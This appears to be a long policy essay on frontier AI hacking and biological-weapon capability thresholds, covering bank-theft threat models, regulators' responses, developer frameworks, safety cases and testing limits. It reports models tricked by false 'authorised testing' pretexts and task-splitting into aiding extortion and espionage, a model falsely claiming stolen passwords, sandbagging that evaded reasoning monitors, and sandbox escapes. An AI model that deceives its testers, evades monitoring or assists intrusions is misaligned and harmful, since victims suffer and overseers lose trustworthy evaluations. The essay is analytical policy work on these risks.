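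An attacker may be able to avoid the bank's own defences by starting with one of its suppliers. A small software company with access to fifty banks may have no security team working at night. In a letter to the US Treasury published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites figures attributing 30 per cent of data breaches across all industries in 2025 to outside vendors. She also cites Federal Reserve research showing that nearly all major financial institutions share many of the same cloud and security providers.

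### Getting the money out

Banks can still stop a fraudulent payment after a thief sends the order. The sending, intermediary and receiving banks can each check it against past behaviour and lists of suspicious names. If someone spots the fraud soon enough, the banks can freeze or recall the funds. The Bangladesh thieves failed mostly because of such checks, which were already in place in 2016.

Thieves then need people to launder the money. These people have to open accounts, sometimes in person, withdraw or convert the money, and risk arrest. A model might help with planning and paperwork, but it cannot supply accomplices. The number of usable accounts may therefore limit bank theft more than the number of networks thieves can enter.

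Cheap attacks weaken that protection but don't remove it. As an invented example, if an attempt costs $1,000 in computing and 1 in 10,000 ends with the thieves keeping $20 million, the average attempt brings in $2,000, twice what it costs. No human team would work through 10,000 banks and suppliers at those odds, but a gang with a compliant model might, until its accomplices were in prison or the banks had learned to recognise its methods.

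Cryptocurrency exchanges are easier targets because nobody can recall a payment once the network has confirmed it. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in one attack, more than eighteen times what the Bangladesh thieves got away with. The FBI attributed the attack to North Korea.

A criminal can also avoid the payment systems by stealing a bank's data or locking its computers, then demanding a ransom. The bank then makes the payment itself, so the thief doesn't have to defeat any fraud checks but still has to launder the proceeds. Warren's letter lists ransomware first among the most common attacks on financial institutions, followed by attacks through suppliers and the skimming of payment cards.

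### What criminals and spies have done with AI

The first large case that Anthropic disclosed, in August 2025, was an extortion scheme. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for weak points, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the networks. It then chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much they could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said one victim was a financial institution.

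In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from scouting the networks to sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each operation. The group breached only a few of its targets. Anthropic did not name them, but said they included technology companies and government agencies.

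Claude's refusal training failed in much the same way both times, with Claude accepting a false claim about who was asking. The extortionist's standing instructions presented the work as authorised security testing. The spies posed as employees of a security company and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Monitoring caught both operations and Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the intruders had broken into real organisations.

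Claude's mistakes also hindered the spies, who had to check its results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and its monitoring works. Security researchers complained that it had released none of the technical traces that would let outsiders confirm its account.

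Both cases came months before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Attackers were therefore breaking into real organisations with models that could not get through a weakly defended practice network by themselves, because people did the parts the models could not. A capability threshold set at fully unaided attacks would be reached too late to cover users like these.

The cases from 2026 suggest that AI is acting more autonomously in cyberattacks. Booz Allen's account of the year includes the Hugging Face incident in July, in which no user had asked for the break-in. It also describes suspected Chinese actors who, by mid-August, had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Neither these operations nor the hackers' search of Android apps emptied a bank. The target was information, which an intruder can copy without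 moving any money.

### How banks and regulators reacted

Mythos Preview alarmed financial officials the day Anthropic announced it, 7 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury that day to make sure they were protecting their systems. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) adds that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television.

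British institutions sounded calmer at first. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that on 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England said the industry was prepared. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, issued a more worried statement. They judged that the best models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", faster and at lower cost, and warned that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become more exposed.

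That is a stronger claim than the AI Security Institute made in April, when it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. But the regulators' advice does not depend on the stronger claim. They want boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix more flaws faster, replace unsupported software, keep track of suppliers and open-source code, and be able to recover quickly. They also suggest automated defences, since people may respond too slowly to an automated attack. The statement adds no new requirements, so its effect depends on how strictly supervisors apply existing ones.

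In a June letter, Warren complained that American supervisors were becoming less strict. She said the Treasury had "merely convened a meeting" and asked for access to Mythos, while regulators were proposing a narrower definition of unsafe banking. Under that proposal, examiners could act on a security weakness only if it was likely to harm the bank's finances materially. These models find flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and it is hard to show that such flaws are likely to cause harm. Warren also cited cuts of almost a third in the workforce of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which scans banks' systems for weaknesses. She is the committee's senior Democrat and has long opposed bank deregulation, but the objection to the word "likely" holds even for readers who support deregulation.

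European and international bodies worried less about theft than about many institutions failing together. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) refers to a "collapse of defensive time buffers" and treats weaknesses shared by many firms as a systemic risk. In an International Monetary Fund note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) recommend controls that limit how far a breach can spread. They also observe that firms have limited private incentives to manage cyber risk well. A bank that skimps on security bears only part of the losses if its failure stops payments elsewhere.

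Access to the best defensive tools was another concern. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) notes that the firms invited into Project Glasswing were American, and that some were financial firms. It says several tools of this kind are likely to appear and spread, whether or not Mythos proves much better than its rivals. By late August the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, was treating the problem as global. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned finance ministers in a letter (FSB, 2026) that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. After the Zero Energy result in December, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

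### Which attackers, and which banks?

The example holds least well for an amateur who asks a model to break into a large bank and move the money. With their safeguards off, the best models may now be able to carry out much of the break-in. But they have not shown that they can stay hidden from a bank's security team, operate its payment systems or get stolen funds past fraud checks, and an amateur has no network of accomplices to launder the proceeds. The model's refusal is therefore not the only thing protecting the money, but it still matters because a failed attack can take systems offline or expose customers' data.

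A moderately skilled criminal who wants a ransom is a much better fit, especially if the target is a small bank, a credit union or a software supplier. These organisations are less likely to have staff watching their networks at night and are often slower to install fixes. The criminal also needs no access to payment systems. By the summer of 2025, people had already carried out such attacks with far weaker models. A compliant model with the abilities measured in 2026 could do most of the skilled work here, and the main obstacles would be the developer's safeguards and whatever basic security the victim has.

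North Korea's state-backed hackers already had the skill to break into banks and a system for laundering the proceeds, so a model adds less to their chance of success in any single attack, but it lets them attack many more targets at once. Limits on access would slow this down only until they have an equally good model of their own, and that delay is short. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight Chinese model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security, though neither finished the hardest one. Anyone can download the Chinese model and remove whatever refusals it has.

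## Where do developers draw the line?

The best models of 2026 could do most of the skilled work in a ransomware attack on a small company, but nobody has shown that they could empty a large bank. A developer setting a capability threshold has to decide which of these harms calls for stronger safeguards, then describe an ability that testers can look for. The natural method is to work backwards from a severe harm by listing the steps that lead to it, finding the step where attackers now fail, and naming the ability that would get them past it.

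### From a severe harm to an ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets a threshold for an AI ability only if it can measure the ability and sees a plausible way for it to lead to harm on that scale. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. Nuclear weapons are still listed for further research. Everyday fraud has no threshold, although OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many less severe harms.

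A single bank theft falls far short of this definition. Thieves would have to repeat the $1.5 billion Bybit theft more than 130 times to reach $200 billion. Hacking could cause severe harm through a great many ordinary attacks or a few attacks on systems whose failure would be disastrous, such as a power grid.

Take ordinary attacks first. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 criminal crews each carry out ten serious break-ins a year, and each break-in costs the victim $5 million, for a total of $25 billion. For each attack, a crew has to pick a target, find a flaw, write an exploit, move through the network and then steal or lock the data. The crews can already do all of this, so the number of people with the skill limits the total damage. Ten times as many crews would do $250 billion of damage without any attack becoming more sophisticated, and the victims would lose most of that whether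 or not the criminals collected a ransom.

The ability to replace skilled people is therefore the one to watch for. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can reach it by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or just the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. The second condition is important because people can do the remaining steps themselves, as the extortionist and the spies who used Claude in 2025 did.

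Power grid operators protect their most important systems well, so an attacker usually needs an unfixed flaw or a method the defenders do not expect. OpenAI considers such novel operations the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". It sets its "Critical" threshold at the point where a model could produce them on demand, which would end the scarcity.

To carry out an attack with a biological weapon, someone has to obtain a dangerous agent, produce it, prepare it and release it. A person with only basic scientific training is likely to fail at the laboratory work, so one concern is a model that can give expert guidance good enough to get a novice through it. An expert might manage a known agent but not be able to design a new one, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate threshold for a model that can replace the world-leading specialists whom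 even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of such specialists.

Thresholds that developers set before working through these steps tend not to last. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the levels first considered, did not need the stronger safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked to understand the threats better. That was a reasonable precaution in 2023, but it meant that the threshold was not based on a particular harm.

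### Compute, capability and risk

Laws often use a threshold based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. OpenAI addresses its duties under both laws in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

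A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it without knowing anything about hacking. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning were giving models new abilities with less training than before, and a better harness can make a model more dangerous without further training. Compute is more useful for deciding when to test. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic would run a full set of tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in training methods, or after six months of other improvements.

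A risk threshold directly states how much harm is tolerable, like the limit H in the formula for added harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. In principle, a developer can derive a capability threshold from such a rule. With the earlier figures of 10,000 attempts a year and $10 million per success, and a limit of $1 billion of added harm a year, added harm reaches the limit when the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The developer then has to judge which abilities would raise it by that much, which no formula can do and which requires people who know how attacks work and where they go wrong.

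Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they are about the harm itself. A company that sets thresholds by capability might be strict about biology and lax about hacking without noticing. But a threshold derived from risk is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. In the example, ten times as many attempts would lower the crossover from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, and a tenth as many would raise it to ten points. A company eager to release a model could pick the estimate that allowed it.

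Testing whether a model can break into a practice network is also imperfect, but two teams can run the same test and compare results. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. They also think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is tolerable, which seems right because the public would bear most of the harm.

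Companies have so far described how severe a harm they want to prevent, but not how likely a harm they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm but gives no acceptable yearly chance of it, and says instead that its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic wants a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it also gives no figure.

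### Three companies' thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It introduced them in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised them in the framework's third version in September 2025. The table compares that version with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed by Anthropic as its newest in early December.

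| Threshold | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model gives novices "meaningful" help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Needed before deployment, with security controls during development |
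| OpenAI, Critical | Either the model finds and exploits zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal alone | Either the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, it makes a regulated or new one without human help | Needed during development too, which must halt until OpenAI has specified what would be enough |
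| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | For known weapons, the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds. For new ones, it replaces scarce experts | Anthropic plans to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better, and recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The model helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google reviews a safety case before general release |

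The measures in Anthropic's last column are the least binding. In February 2026, the company turned its earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry, alongside plans of its own, because it worried that pausing alone would give less careful rivals the lead.

Once a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company can no longer rely on the model being unable to pose severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI still judged that its most advanced models could not pose such risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. The first it treated as Critical, GPT-6 Astra, followed on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

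OpenAI's hacking thresholds also address risks from the model itself, not only from malicious users. A model skilled at hacking that could act alone for long periods might get around the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to contain it, and the company would then struggle to track every other risk. At the High threshold, OpenAI therefore also requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company.

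Two weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company thought the document, which mostly dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The levels seem to have survived so far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, repeats both Critical conditions in their 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers protections at each stage of a model's life, from research through use by staff to public release. OpenAI also rated its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the existing scale.

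### Why Anthropic has no threshold for hacking

Besides its two thresholds for weapons, Anthropic has one for misaligned models that people rely on in high-stakes settings and one for models that automate research. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its usage policy covers lesser harms, and separate compliance documents address the definitions in laws such as Senate Bill 53.

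The two companies thus start from different harms. A wave of ransomware that cost $250 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might not destabilise the world. But severity alone is a doubtful reason for leaving hacking out, because an attack that stopped payments in several countries at once would almost certainly be destabilising.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public even though it had no published threshold for doing so. Without one, outsiders have no standard for judging whether Anthropic acted soon enough or when it may relax the restrictions.

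### Whose success, and compared with what?

Thresholds for biological weapons usually specify who is getting the help. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to "novice" users, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. Novices matter because there are many of them and few could succeed today. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns help to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, since an amateur could not use the advice. It also involves greater harm, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

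The hacking thresholds mostly specify the target instead of the user. This makes sense, because a model with internet access can carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas a person still has to do most laboratory work. But whether a model meets the threshold then depends heavily on which targets count. Some of the most likely victims are poorly defended organisations, such as small hospitals with old software. These hospitals are not "reasonably hardened", so a model that could break into every one of them might fall short of OpenAI's first condition for High. It would have to qualify under the second, which covers finding and exploiting flaws.

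A threshold also needs a baseline, and fixing the baseline to a date keeps a developer from presenting each release as a small step beyond its rivals' models. OpenAI's baseline in biology is the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

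OpenAI's High threshold for hacking refers to removing "existing" bottlenecks but gives no date for judging which ones exist. Once a freely available model has removed a bottleneck, a company could argue that its own next model doesn't remove an existing one. OpenAI does not appear to have used this argument, but setting a date would rule it out.

Developers must also decide how far below the line to act, because a model may improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would trigger an alarm once a model reached one sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. Anthropic would test again before effective compute had grown more than fourfold, so a model that only just avoided the alarm would reach at most two thirds (4/6) of the dangerous level by the next test.

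The arithmetic works only if testers can tell how far a model is from the dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to measure that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. Its revised policy replaced the factor of six with informal forecasts and required the company to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, so weak evidence counts against the model. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its tests, meant to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

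In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause in some internal work on Astra because the company could not "rule out" that the model was Critical. OpenAI did not reach a firm conclusion until more than three weeks later. Acting on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong delays a developer's work somewhat, but waiting for proof could mean working with a dangerous model under safeguards meant for a weaker one.

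### Are the terms too vague?

Much of the wording leaves room for argument. OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems. It doesn't say how many systems, and taken literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws. When OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, it summarised the condition more loosely, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is easier to meet than the original "without human intervention", since a person could intervene occasionally without guiding each step. The looser reading led to more caution here, but the same flexibility could let a company decide that a model has not crossed the threshold.

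Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on interpretation. Months before Astra, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had built exploits for fully updated programs and escaped the sandboxes of a browser and an operating system. Under OpenAI's definition, someone could reasonably have called it Critical, or argued that these were not yet "many" critical systems. Anthropic had no hacking threshold, so it never had to settle the question in public.

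Words that describe how much a model helps, such as "meaningful" and "significantly", are also unclear. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The relative increase is tenfold, but the absolute increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point. With 100 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths from each success, the model would add 900 expected deaths a year. One reader could call this help meaningful and another negligible, unless the developer has said whether it counts relative increases, absolute increases or expected deaths.

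Google DeepMind has dropped its numerical threshold for hacking. Its framework of February 2025 referred to a model that cut the cost or resources of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Under the September version, the model only has to help enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to what matters, because a tenfold saving on an attack is harmless if nobody wants to make that attack. But the new threshold gives testers almost nothing to look for, because it is nearly circular.

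Developers have reasons for keeping the wording loose. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger requires, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also found detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid. It now says it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic admits that this has a drawback, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

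Anthropic's attempt to define automated AI research shows that a numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. The February 2026 version referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which might not double progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, through three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement.

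In July Anthropic said that it would not count as crossing the threshold if progress stayed level only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it was still refining the definition while judging models against it. In February it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

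The number did help in one way, by making the definition precise enough for readers to spot the ambiguity. "Significantly" is too vague to correct in the same way. The developers are right that a test chosen today may be useless in two years, but a company doesn't need to fix its tests years ahead. It could keep its general wording and publish, before it tests each new model, which results would count as crossing the line. For hacking, it could specify the kinds of system, the number of successful exploits and the amount of human help allowed. If it then had good reason to change those criteria, it could explain why, and outsiders could judge whether the new evidence or the release date had prompted the change.

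## How does a developer know that a model has crossed the line?

Testers can't let a model attack a power grid to see whether it could, so they rely on the easier proxy tasks used in inability arguments. If a model can't find and exploit flaws in a practice program, even with good tools and many attempts, it almost certainly can't break into a well-defended company.

Testing a model on an easier task can rule out success at the harder one but can't confirm it. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model could carry out a certain attack. They expect a model with that ability to pass the proxy test 99 per cent of the time, and a model without it to pass half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.5 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises only to 33 per cent.

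A failure is this informative only if the testers got the best out of the model. Researchers call this elicitation, which involves giving the model tools, prompting it well and sometimes training it further. If poor elicitation let a capable model pass only 60 per cent of the time, and the other figures stayed the same, a failure would lower the chance that the model is capable only from 20 per cent to 17 per cent.

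### A safety case for a model that can't hack

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. It was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The template starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test.

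The developer first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones, because it can test only for attacks that someone has already thought of. It therefore promises to watch for new kinds after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. That promise is weak, because a new attack could do damage before anyone noticed it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If the model's weights are open, the developer can't withdraw it at all. This part of the safety case depends on the developer's vigilance, so even a case based on the model's inability to cause harm includes something like a safeguard.

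For familiar kinds of attack, the developer has to claim that it has picked the right ones to test. Goemans and colleagues describe each attack as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. The developer focuses on the combinations that need the least skill but would still do unacceptable harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. In their main example, someone with no technical expertise in security wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The list of attacks could have gaps because governments keep some methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest consulting national cybersecurity authorities.

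The template uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a string of characters hidden in the target system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To choose a pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score without AI. Experiments can provide those figures, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. Testers under pressure to approve a release might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly. Skills that look harmless in separate tests could also be dangerous in combination.

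Testers can also be wrong about which tasks are easier. Irregular grouped the challenges in its FrontierCyber test by predicted difficulty before trying them on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges but 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. Proxy tests rely on the assumption that a model that can do a harder task can also do an easier one, so such mismatches weaken even an otherwise well-run test.

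The developer must then claim that it ran the tests in suitable ways. A novice may get poor results by chatting with a model, while a skilled criminal builds an agent around the same model and has it work through an attack alone. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to consider both automated tests and experiments with human users.

The claim that elicitation was thorough needs its own support. To meet the highest standard, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, build a good harness, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of similar tasks done well. They keep refining this setup until no avoidable failures remain and more effort brings little improvement. But outsiders may still get better results after release. Someone might build a superior harness and keep it secret, or a government might fine-tune the model on a private collection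 of software flaws. The template and Clymer and colleagues both allow for this with a margin of safety, though nobody knows how large it should be.

Last, the developer must claim that the model wasn't sandbagging, which is researchers' term for failing on purpose. A model might sandbag to avoid being shut down or restricted, for example.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. A developer who was 95 per cent sure of each of six independent claims could be only 74 per cent sure that all six were true.

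### Hidden ability

A model's refusal training can hide its ability without any intent to deceive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. With the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, OpenAI wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how for making a biological weapon. Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, compared with the experts' 80 per cent. But it had refused or avoided many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The second figure is probably too high, since Astra would have got some of those questions wrong. But a tester who looked only at the first figure might have concluded that the model had less of this know-how than the experts.

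For some tests of more dangerous abilities, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply instead of refusing, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is harder to deal with. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive testers this way. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could sandbag undetected by the monitors that read its written reasoning. The tests were designed to push Astra into evading the monitors, so they show that it can hide an ability, but they don't show that it hid any in the tests that decided its rating.

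Fine-tuning offers some protection against a model that fails tests deliberately, because a model trained on good demonstrations could keep failing only by resisting the training. Fine-tuning can still fail to reveal an ability if the demonstrations are poor, or if the model would succeed by a method the demonstrators didn't think of.

Sandbagging, or deliberately failing a test, makes a model look weaker than it is, so it could undermine OpenAI's conclusion that Astra falls short of the Critical threshold in biology, but not its finding that Astra is dangerously good at hacking. The biology conclusion relies on four tests in which Astra scored below the pass mark. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version on at least three of them, which guards against refusal but not necessarily against sandbagging. OpenAI says the pass marks for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it based them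 partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### The zone of ambiguity

By early 2026, Claude models were passing most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous too.

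Results from studies of what people can do with AI in biology differ greatly between computer-based tasks and lab work. In Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that many novices didn't know how to use them well.

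Laboratory work also requires steady hands, clean technique and an eye for unhealthy cells. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, both AI and internet access. The other 76 had only the internet. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

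Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

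Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). AI users did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the work, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

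The trial was too small to establish whether AI helped, because the tasks were harder than expected. It was designed for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates observed, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect, but stronger evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

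The participants' records help explain why the models' high test scores didn't lead to success in the laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not be able to spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching. Yet 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. A more practised user might have got more help from the same models, so the trial could understate the danger even though the tests overstate it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

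Even a better trial would produce its results late. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran this trial notes that companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. This trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but finding people able to run one is a greater obstacle than the cost.

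Someone also has to translate laboratory results into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Their estimate rests on judgements about how many people would try and what else would stop them, which no laboratory trial can measure.

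### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. For earlier models, Anthropic had been able to make the case, as its policy required, that they were still far enough from the threshold.

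OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. It treated the system as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, the company had announced that its models were approaching this threshold and described the protections it was preparing, so it didn't have to design them all at the last minute.

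Neither company could have used the results of the laboratory trial. The trial began in late June, after the release of Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or deploy it without the stronger safeguards for about nine months, and it still would not have had a clear answer.

In September 2026, OpenAI was still uncertain about biology and was treating Astra as High as a precaution. Astra exceeded the pass mark on three of the four relevant tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the fourth, which involved fixing errors in published laboratory methods, Astra scored 45 per cent, below the expert mark of 54, even with its refusals counted as correct. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

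### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was Critical. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

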